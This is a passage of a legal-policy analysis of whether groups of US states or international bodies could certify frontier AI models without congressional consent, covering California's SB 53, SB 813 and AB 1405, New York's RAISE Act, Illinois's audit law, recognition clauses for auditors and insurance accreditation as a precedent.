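# Legal authority for multistate and international bodies that certify frontier AI systems

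## What a certifier of frontier AI does and where its authority can come from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. A certifier of frontier AI is a body that formally decides, based on evidence, whether such a model or its developer meets a stated standard of safety or security. Certifiers already do comparable work for radio transmitters, electrical equipment and food, but no treaty or US statute establishes one for frontier AI. Whether a group of US states, or a body that works across national borders, could hold the authority to certify without an act of the national legislature depends on where that authority comes from and what the body would use it for. Since no such body exists, no court has ruled on one, and most of the relevant law comes from insurance, taxation, climate policy and finance.

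"Most capable" is too vague for a statute. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations, the arithmetic steps that computers perform while training a model. The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in Congress, has the same threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) defined frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, but acknowledged that this was too imprecise for regulators to use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, arguing that capability tracks risk more closely than computing power does. They may well be right about risk, but a body with legal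 power over companies has to be able to tell them in advance whether they fall under it. The computing threshold works better for that purpose because a developer can estimate its training operations before a run begins, whereas its distance from the best system depends on what its rivals have achieved.

### Audit, certification and accreditation

Suppose a developer claims that its new model will not help a novice make a biological weapon, and that thieves could not easily copy the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). In an audit, an outside firm tests the model, reads the security records, interviews staff, compares its findings with a written standard and delivers a report. Certification is the decision, based on that report, about whether the developer meets the standard. Either the auditing firm or a separate body may make it. The report and the certificate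 are of little use if the auditor is incompetent or has a financial stake in the result, so another body examines the auditor. Accreditation is that body's formal decision that the auditor is competent and independent.

The distinction follows ISO/IEC 17000, an international vocabulary standard that *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) explains for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Under the standard, certification is always done by a third party, independent of both the maker and the user. A developer that tests its own model and announces that the model passed has issued a "supplier's declaration of conformity", however thorough the tests.

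Different bodies can do the auditing, certification and accreditation. An audit produces information, while certification produces a decision to which a legislature can attach consequences. Accreditation determines who may make those decisions, so a government can use it to keep control of private certifiers without examining any products. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI, in which a non-profit "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's accreditation and the government would approve the non-profit's standards. They model it on the board that oversees the accountants of US public companies. A group of states could likewise leave testing to private firms and share only the work of approving them.

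Frontier AI is harder to certify than most products. A certified radio changes little after its test, but developers constantly alter their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security and the systems it uses only internally. They grade audits on four levels of assurance, and at the highest, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, so a certificate issued today would depend partly on the developer's honesty.

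A certifier also needs an agreed standard to certify against, however much legal authority it has. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. He speaks for an industry with an interest in delay, but his point is sound.

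### Five powers a certifier might hold

A certifier's possible powers, from weakest to strongest, are to assess developers that volunteer, issue certificates that a court or agency takes into account, compel access to models and records, make certification a condition of sale or use, and order a system stopped.

A certifier needs little more than a contract to assess developers that volunteer. The developer agrees to give access, and can decline if it dislikes the terms. The certifier can be a private firm, a foreign institute or an association of state officials, though a public agency also needs its own legislature's authority to spend money on the work. Most close scrutiny of frontier models already happens this way. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according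 to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Brundage and colleagues point to problems that CAISI and its British counterpart found and that developers fixed before release. They also observe that developers usually grant access through bespoke contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

A certificate can have weak or strong legal weight. In the weak form, it is evidence in a negligence suit, where a court asks whether the developer took reasonable care. A certificate from a competent, independent body may help show that it did, and a court can admit that evidence and find it persuasive without a special statute. In the strong form, a rule provides that the certificate shifts the burden of proof, limits liability or satisfies a regulatory duty. Normally, only a legislature, or an agency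 acting under power from one, can make such a rule. A state legislature can do so for claims under its own law, which governs most injury suits. Agencies can also rely on certificates without requiring anyone to get one. The Environmental Protection Agency's ENERGY STAR label is voluntary, but the agency relies on independent certifiers to protect the label's integrity, as Carnahan and Phelps describe.

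No private body can give itself the power to compel access. It can include a right of inspection in a contract, but if the developer refuses, its remedy is to sue for breach or refuse to certify. An official who demands entry or documents from an unwilling company needs a statute that grants the power, specifies who may use it and sets a penalty for refusal. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts government searches, also protects business premises and records, so the company must usually have a chance to contest the demand before a neutral decision-maker. The demand would be unusually intrusive for AI. Brundage and colleagues think auditors need access to model internals, training processes, information about how computing power is allocated, and staff for interviews.

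To make certification a condition of sale or use, the law must prohibit the sale or use of uncertified systems and penalize violations. Private firms can do the certifying, as they do for radio equipment. Transmitters sold in the United States need certification from a private firm approved by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also requires those firms to keep checking products after certification. A firm's refusal keeps a transmitter off the market only because federal law bars the sale of uncertified ones. A large customer can impose a similar condition by contract, but only on its own purchases. Anderljung and colleagues thought voluntary certification would probably not be enough for frontier AI, and discussed two stronger options: an authority with power to punish non-compliance, and a licence for deploying and perhaps even for developing a model.

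An order to stop a running system goes further than withdrawing a certificate. Withdrawal stops a system only if a law makes the certificate a condition of use and someone enforces that law. A stop order needs a statute that says who may issue it, on what finding and for how long. It also needs a fair hearing, which in an emergency may come after the order, and review by a court. American legislators have been wary of such orders. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, included obligations on the full shutdown of models, but CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Recent proposals in Congress go further. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of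 Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Both would give the power to a cabinet officer rather than a certifier.

### What "without national consent" means

An arrangement can lack the consent of the national legislature in three senses, and the legal consequences differ.

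A certifier of frontier AI may lack a federal statute that creates it or gives it powers. This is a serious obstacle for a federal agency, which has only the powers Congress has given it, but not for a state acting alone, since states pass laws on their own authority.

A certifier that relies on an agreement between states may lack congressional consent to that agreement. Article I, section 10 of the Constitution bars a state from entering an agreement or compact with another state, or with a foreign power, unless Congress consents. Congress only approves or declines to approve what the states have negotiated. The courts have read the clause more narrowly than its words suggest, and many agreements between states operate lawfully without a vote in Congress.

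An international certifier may also be founded without a ratified treaty. The President can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators present have voted for it, but Presidents also make executive agreements without that vote, and officials sign understandings that are not legally binding. A body founded in either way can meet and publish standards, but that does not necessarily mean it can require anything of a company.

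The absence of consent can amount to a prohibition only in the second sense. If an agreement falls within the clause as the courts read it, the states may not make it unless Congress consents. The lack of a statute or a treaty does not by itself forbid anything, and while Congress stays silent, a state or an international body can go as far as its other sources of authority allow. But a later federal statute within Congress's powers can displace whatever states build in the meantime, and a developer deciding whether to invest in certification would have to consider that risk.

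### States, the federal government and international bodies

The US Constitution gives the federal government specific powers, including the power to regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and leaves the rest to the states or the people. A state therefore does not need a grant of power from the Constitution to pass a safety law. It has a general power to protect the health and safety of its residents, which lawyers call the police power. States use this power to regulate buildings, insurance and the professions, and in principle they can also use it to require AI developers to undergo an audit.

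That power has external limits. Valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, an effect known as preemption. Courts also strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has not acted. A state can regulate what companies do or sell within its borders, but its officials cannot enforce its law in another state without help, which is a large part of why states might want a joint certifier.

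A President cannot repeal a state law, and an executive order with no statute behind it does not displace one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the administration's main moves against state AI laws between December 2025 and November 2026 were an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which was a statute. The title states the privacy group's case a little too broadly, because an agency can displace state law with a binding regulation if Congress has given it the power to make one. The executive can also sue, or attach conditions to federal money within the limits that Congress has set.

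Governments create international bodies by agreement, and the agreement normally binds governments, not companies. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which is typical, encourages member countries to accept test results and certificates from other members, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are equivalent to their own. If an importing country rejects a manufacturer's certificate, the manufacturer has no claim of its own under that agreement and has to persuade its government to take up the matter.

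Even a binding international judgment may have no direct effect inside the United States. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a ruling by the International Court of Justice that certain Mexican prisoners were owed a fresh review of their convictions and sentences. International law obliged the United States to comply, but the Supreme Court held that the ruling did not bind the Texas courts, because neither the treaties involved nor any act of Congress had made it enforceable as domestic law. It follows fairly directly that a finding by an international AI certifier would not, on its own, oblige a developer in California to do anything. Some state or national law would have to give it effect, or the developer would have to agree by contract. The European Union is the major exception. Its regulations bind companies directly because the member states ratified treaties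 that give the regulations that force.

### The position in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI statutes, but only the Illinois law requires an outside audit. Congress has passed no comprehensive frontier AI law. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, dates from 23 July. As introduced, it would require independent audits and bar states from adding new audit requirements. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, but her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, with a Republican President still in office. At the panel that Keith covered, a Utah legislator and the head of a privacy group both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year, while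 Schruers expected some federal action but was unsure how broad it would be. The companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The European Union has its own binding rules in the AI Act.

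## What California, New York and Illinois already authorise

A joint certifier set up by several states would take its powers from their laws. A state agency can share only the functions its legislature has given it, and anything more would need new statutes. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure of safety plans and incidents, and none requires a certificate before a company releases a model.

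### California's disclosure law, SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It deals largely with public reporting of capabilities, intended uses, risks and safety incidents, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

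A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework explains how the company judges whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also covers how the company reduces that risk, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors. A developer that uses no outside assessors can probably comply by saying so. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them.

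Developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, unless they follow a federal reporting rule that the office has accepted as equivalent. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only the Attorney General can sue over violations, which carry penalties of up to $1 million each.

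SB 53 lets California officials receive documents, but gives them no power to enter a laboratory, test a model or hold back a release, so California could not lend those powers to a joint body under this law. Sharing the documents might also be difficult. The law lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or joint bodies, and "state agencies" in a California statute would normally mean California's own. A joint certifier could read what developers publish, but would probably need an amendment to receive the confidential reports.

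### SB 813 and designated verifiers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, after the state senate approved the final text by 37 votes to none. The law has the Government Operations Agency, which is responsible for state technology and purchasing, accredit private auditors by designating them as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Descriptions of the law vary because legislators rewrote it several times. For instance, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text beneath a summary of an abandoned version.

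An auditor applies to become an IVO by giving the agency evidence of its qualifications and a description of its proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The company under assessment may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, which must take account of failings including misrepresentation, poor documentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses.

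After its first year, an IVO reports annually to the agency and the legislature. It summarizes its standards and methods and discloses changes in its governance, its funding and the information in its application. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 813 does not require it to tell the state what it found at any developer, so the agency could supervise an IVO for years without seeing any of its audits.

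SB 813 also does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and it expressly states that an audit is not a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system in California. State purchasing, which Newsom's earlier order N-5-26 addresses, might still give companies a commercial reason to seek an audit. An IVO that wants to see model weights or interview staff has to negotiate for access, as auditors do now.

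SB 813 defines an AI auditor as "a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit, or corporation". That list does not include a commission of state governments, and courts often read "person" to exclude public bodies, so such a commission might not qualify as an IVO. The states could avoid this problem by founding a non-profit corporation. The criteria also refer to a system or model "in operation", which could exclude the testing of unreleased models if a court read it strictly. That would be a serious gap for frontier AI, because much testing is meant to find dangers before release.

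The agency has more freedom in choosing its sources. It must consider existing standards from government agencies and from national and international auditing organizations, and it must align its own criteria with established ones where practicable. It must also try to avoid duplication by accepting reports, assessments and audits prepared for substantially similar requirements, if they meet California's. An auditor that had already passed a joint body's review could presumably submit the same documents to the agency. However, the reuse rule covers only the requirements in the section on IVO designation, and California would still make the designation decision. Under SB 813 as it stands, a joint body could most easily serve as a source of criteria and evidence for the agency.

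### How much an audit counts in court

SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the original version would have had the Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. These organizations would have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from models that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, the developer would have had an affirmative defence: it could defeat the claim by proving that the model was certified at the time.

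Legislators first weakened that protection to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. They then removed both the presumption and the certificates. A later version would have created a state commission to publish two sets of standards for AI auditors to apply, one for legal compliance and one for safety well beyond it, according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law has no commission, and the agency's criteria are for choosing auditors, so California can approve auditors but has no state safety standard for them to apply.

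The remaining provision is a rule of evidence. In a suit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The rule applies whatever the audit's result, so a developer could cite a clean audit and a plaintiff could cite a critical one that the developer ignored. Failure to comply with a standard under the law does not by itself create liability.

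This is close to the weak legal weight that a certificate could have without a special statute, though the rule should at least discourage a court from excluding the audit as irrelevant. The rule could soon matter in practice, since CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The California legislature could make a joint body's certificates count for more in suits under California law, but it considered stronger protection for certified developers in SB 813 and chose not to enact it.

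### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

The status that SB 813 offers auditors is optional, but AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the same day, requires them to register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the Government Operations Agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses the same term for an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft defined it as an audit of whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. A company's procedures are easier to audit than the system itself, but they provide less evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

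Registered auditors pay an annual fee, display their registration number in advertisements and give each client a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. They may not audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also may not seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, but the enacted law apparently lets them begin negotiating once the audit is over. Because few people are qualified and developers' jobs pay very well, the hope of such a job could influence an auditor long before any negotiation.

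The public can report misconduct through the registry. The agency may investigate, remove an auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement body. Accountants and accounting firms in good standing with the California Board of Accountancy can be exempt from some of the disclosure and independence rules, and that board would investigate complaints against them.

AB 1405 controls who may audit, but it does not require developers to commission audits. A joint certifier's auditors would have to register under it, wherever they were headquartered, if they examined a company's controls for compliance with California law after 2028. Under SB 813's definition, auditors who tested a model only against a foreign or private standard probably would not have to register. States designing a joint scheme could persuade California's legislature to exempt the scheme's auditors from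 applying separately, as it partly exempted accountants.

### The deadlines in Executive Order N-9-26

The two statutes give the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 for the IVO criteria and until 1 January 2029 for the registry. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, shortened both periods. The agency must now publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. By 1 December 2027 it must complete the work required by section 11549.82(a) of the Government Code and begin the actions required by section 11549.82(b). The order does not describe that work, but Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* identifies it as key work on the auditor registry.

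Auditors may therefore be able to register about a year before they have to. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029, because a Governor can tell an agency to move faster but cannot move up a start date set by the legislature. The new deadlines are instructions within the administration, and the order creates no rights enforceable against the state, so an auditor could not sue under it if the agency were late.

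### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with California's usual 15 days. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

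The RAISE Act also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in New York. The office will assess large developers and report every year. It would be an obvious partner for a joint body because the department is used to examining companies. However, the Act requires no outside audit and has no equivalent of California's IVOs. New York could send officials to help design a joint scheme, but under the Act developers could still refuse the scheme's auditors.

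Illinois's SB 315 requires the developers it covers to be audited, whereas developers can decline assessment by a Californian IVO. Even a highly critical audit report would not by itself keep a model off the market.

Illinois's audit requirement may be the most useful existing provision for a joint certifier because it creates demand for auditors, without which accreditation has little value. California has a more developed process for approving auditors but does not require developers to use them. A joint scheme could combine the two if Illinois accepted the auditors the scheme approved.

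The table compares the three states' current laws with the five powers a certifier might hold. The New York and Illinois entries on shutdown orders draw on the CSIS comparison of frontier AI rules.

| Power | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess developers that volunteer | Yes, by contract; the state can designate IVOs for the work | Yes, by contract | Yes, by contract |
| Issue certificates that courts or agencies take into account | No state certificate; an audit is relevant but not conclusive in a suit over harm | No state certificate; an audit can be ordinary evidence | No state certificate; an audit can be ordinary evidence |
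| Compel access to models and records | Developers must disclose frameworks, incidents and risk summaries; no compulsory audit | Developers must disclose frameworks and incidents; no compulsory audit | Developers must undergo an outside audit |
| Make certification a condition of sale or use | No | No | No; the duty is to be audited |
| Order a system stopped | No; a state report proposes it | No shutdown provision | No shutdown provision |

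### California's proposals for stronger powers

In Executive Order N-9-26, Newsom also asked for recommendations on whether to change the law to place IVOs inside developers' laboratories, have IVOs verify the safety documents that developers file, require a "kill switch" for frontier models and widen the definition of a reportable incident. The Government Operations Agency answered in November with a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

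Under the report's proposals, the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The release applies the standards to "all AI companies", but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which is based on reporting by the Anadolu news agency, describes duties only for major developers of advanced models. A bill would have to specify which companies are covered, because a testing regime built for a handful of frontier developers could be unworkable for thousands of small companies.

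Under these proposals, IVOs would need a state licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or expertise. According to UA.News, they would turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously with sufficient access, and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would fill the main gaps in SB 813, which lets developers refuse an assessment and gives the state no right to the results. It would also let California compel access, a power it could try to share with other states.

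The report more tentatively suggests that California consider having state officials assign auditors, so that developers would no longer choose their own. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. His testimony is persuasive because METR depends on those relationships for its own work. SB 813 forbids payment that depends on an audit's result, but an auditor can still fear losing the next contract. Assigning auditors would remove much of that fear, and several states could do it together.

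The shutdown proposal departs furthest from current law. UA.News reports that officials with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk of losing human control, could order a developer to halt a model immediately. The order would take effect before court review, though the developer could challenge it and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

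In this form, the proposal has the main elements of a lawful stop order. CalMatters adds that the power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system. That condition would narrow the power, and legislators would need to decide whether officials must first ask the company to act or may skip that step in urgent cases. The report also recommends that developers of large systems show that they can shut down their models, a requirement similar to one in the vetoed SB 1047.

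Other recommendations would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research. A surcharge on the fees companies pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service.

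Neither the Governor's summary of the recommendations nor the longer list in CalMatters includes a joint certifier or an agreement with another state or a foreign government. The closest recommendation is that the state's standards refer to national and international ones. When Newsom released the report in Washington, he asked Congress and the President to adopt the state's framework or use it as a floor, but he did not propose that California share its authority.

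The recommendations are not binding, and California needs new legislation before it can license verifiers, compel audits or order a shutdown. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for voluntary IVOs by May, and the legislature may be debating whether to make verification compulsory at the same time. If verification becomes compulsory, the agency may have to revise the criteria soon after publishing them.

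## Parallel state laws and shared recognition of auditors

States can share one certifier without a formal agreement if each passes a similar law and accepts the same auditor, standard or report as meeting its own rule. The certifier needs no joint charter from the states, because its reports take effect in each state under that state's own statute. Each legislature also remains free to repeal its law, so parallel statutes do not normally amount to a compact that needs congressional consent.

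California, New York and Illinois already have similar laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as built on one core template. New York adopted the template under pressure from its governor. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law, and the compromise brought in much of California's wording. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also adopted California's revenue test and cut New York's maximum penalties by 90%. The states therefore arrived at similar laws without negotiating with one another.

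Even when state laws impose similar duties, a developer must still prove the same thing to several agencies. A recognition clause would remove this duplication by letting one jurisdiction accept compliance with another's law, or an audit or certificate from there, as meeting its own rule. All three laws have such a clause, but the clauses provide for recognition of federal oversight, not that of other states.

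### What the recognition clauses accept

The clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents. The Office of Emergency Services may designate "one or more federal laws, regulations, or guidance documents" whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but it need not require any report to California. Once a developer declares to the office that it intends to rely on a designated document, it satisfies California's reporting rules by following the federal ones, and a breach of the federal ones violates California law. If the document stops meeting the conditions, the office must revoke the designation.

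The office thus has discretion over which documents to designate, but acceptance is automatic once it has designated a document and a developer has opted in. The clause also covers guidance, which may not be binding under federal law, but a developer that opts into designated guidance takes on a duty that California's Attorney General can enforce. A legislature could make a joint certifier's voluntary standard enforceable in the same way by replacing the word "federal" with a broader term, subject to the limits on delegating state power to outside bodies.

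New York's clause is almost identical, judging by IRMI's close restatement in *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The state's new AI office may designate federal documents under the same two conditions, again only for incident reporting.

Illinois's clause goes further by also covering the developer's safety framework and the independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*. That piece and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) both describe the clause as limited to federal standards, so a future federal audit could replace the Illinois one, but an audit under another state's law could not. The official bill summary, reproduced in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), refers more broadly to "interoperability with certain regulatory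 regimes", which could be read to include other states.

None of the three clauses accepts another state's audit, which is understandable, since no other state requires one that Illinois could accept. At the federal level, Latham & Watkins note that President Trump signed an executive order in June creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, but they think the administration would have to add audit, reporting and risk-assessment requirements before its framework could qualify.

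### One audit report in several states

Suppose a large developer hires a firm registered in California to perform its annual audit under Illinois law in 2029. Illinois's audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 and California's ban on unregistered auditors begins a year later, so both would be in force.

Illinois law gives no special weight to the California registration. It requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor, and Latham & Watkins' account of the law includes no advance approval by an agency. A qualified firm from any state can therefore do the work, and states that allow this do not need to recognize each other's auditors.

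California bars unregistered firms from its audit market, but the ban might not cover an audit confined to Illinois law. Because the two states' duties overlap so much, an auditor examining a developer's safety framework would usually be checking compliance with both, so a cautious firm would register in California.

The registered firm must then follow some rules stricter than Illinois's. It may not audit a system that it materially helped to design or operate. It also may not assign to the audit anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for its subject, according to the enacted text that CalMatters reproduces. The same team can serve both states if it meets the stricter rule on each point.

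One document can also satisfy both laws. Illinois requires the auditor to state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain every material deviation, assess internal controls and describe its methods. California adds a description of the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. That description would help a regulator in another state, who needs to know how much the auditor could not check.

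Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send a redacted copy to the Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer keeps the unredacted version. A third state would therefore be relying on the findings without seeing their full basis, which Illinois officials might not have seen either. The table shows what effect the report could have in each place.

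| Use of the report | Recognition |
|---|---|
| Meeting the annual audit duty in Illinois | Automatic if the auditor and report satisfy the law; the Attorney General can dispute this in court |
| Supporting the auditor's application to become a California IVO | Discretionary; the agency must allow reuse where practicable, if the report meets its requirements |
| Evidence in a California suit over harm | Relevant but not conclusive if the audit followed a standard identified under SB 813; otherwise ordinary evidence |
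| Replacing incident reports in California or New York | Missing; only designated federal rules can do this |
| Meeting an audit duty in a third state | Missing unless that state's law provides for it |

The last row may soon matter, because Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license IVOs. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition predicts a bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that worked on the Illinois and California laws, so its forecast may be optimistic. But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that California's laws signalled what other states would do.

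A state drafting such a bill could require every auditor to obtain its own approval, which is safe but repeats California's work. It could instead name the states whose approval it accepts. That is simple, but the list would soon be out of date. Or it could let an agency accept any auditor approved under substantially equivalent rules, and require the agency to withdraw acceptance if those rules weaken. This last option seems best, and it closely follows the clauses that California and New York already apply to federal standards.

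### Uniform laws and the accountants' precedent

States have long coordinated statutes through the Uniform Law Commission, a body of state-appointed lawyers that drafts model legislation. Its drafts become law only when a legislature enacts them, often with changes. Its best-known product, the Uniform Commercial Code, still gives businesses broadly the same law of sales and secured lending across the country. A uniform AI audit act could likewise set one definition of an audit, one test of independence and one recognition clause, but it would not provide anyone to judge whether a particular auditor was competent.

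Accountants have come closer to solving that problem. Many states have let accountants licensed elsewhere practise without a second licence if their home state's requirements were substantially equivalent. Statutes often relied on a service run by the national association of accountancy boards to decide which states qualified. The association itself had no power over accountants, but state law gave its findings legal effect.

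California's auditor registry uses this system. AB 1405's partial exemption for accountants covers those authorized under Article 5.1 of the state's accountancy law, which allows qualifying accountants from other states to practise in California. An accountant licensed in Illinois could therefore register as an AI auditor and rely partly on that status. No other provision in the new AI laws comes closer to recognizing another state's approval, but an accountancy licence does not show that its holder can test a model for dangerous capabilities.

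### What insurance accreditation achieves

Insurance is the most developed precedent. An insurer may sell policies in all 50 states, and each state has an interest in whether the insurer can pay claims. Fifty separate examinations of the same accounts would be wasteful, so states rely mainly on the regulator in the insurer's home state, which works only if that regulator is competent.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, has accredited state insurance departments since 1990. Reviewers check whether the state has adopted the required solvency laws and whether its department examines companies properly and has enough qualified staff. Each department undergoes a full review every five years, with lighter checks in between. All 50 states are now accredited.

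The NAIC cannot order a state to do any of this. The legal force comes from state statutes based on its model law on examinations. Under the model law, a commissioner may accept another state's examination of an insurer only if that state's department was accredited at the time, or if accredited examiners supervised or took part in the work. A state that loses accreditation therefore exposes its home insurers to repeat examinations by other states, which gives those insurers good reason to lobby their legislature to comply. Fear of federal regulation also encouraged states to comply. The programme began after a series of insurer failures in the 1980s, when members of Congress were asking whether the states could regulate insurers adequately.

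The sanction has limits. New York went without accreditation for years after its legislature failed to pass some of the required laws, yet its large insurers kept doing business across the country. In the early 1990s, the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, criticized the programme's standards as too general and too leniently applied. A state with as important a market as New York could evidently defy the group and tolerate the consequences, and California might have similar freedom in AI.

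In the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, Congress expressly left insurance regulation to the states. No such statute exists for AI. Since 2010, federal law has also barred states from refusing an insurer credit for its reinsurance if the insurer's home state is accredited and allows the credit. But the rule on examinations predates the 2010 law and shows that accreditation can have practical force through state law alone.

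An AI version could have a group of state officials review and accredit each state's process for approving auditors. Each participating legislature would then let its agency accept reports from auditors approved by an accredited state. This design is inferred from insurance, where insurers supported accreditation because it spared them duplicate examinations. AI developers would have less incentive at first, because only Illinois now requires a frontier audit. Until a second state requires one, states would be building a shared system mainly in anticipation of duplicate audits.

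### Ball's private certifiers and Fathom's bills

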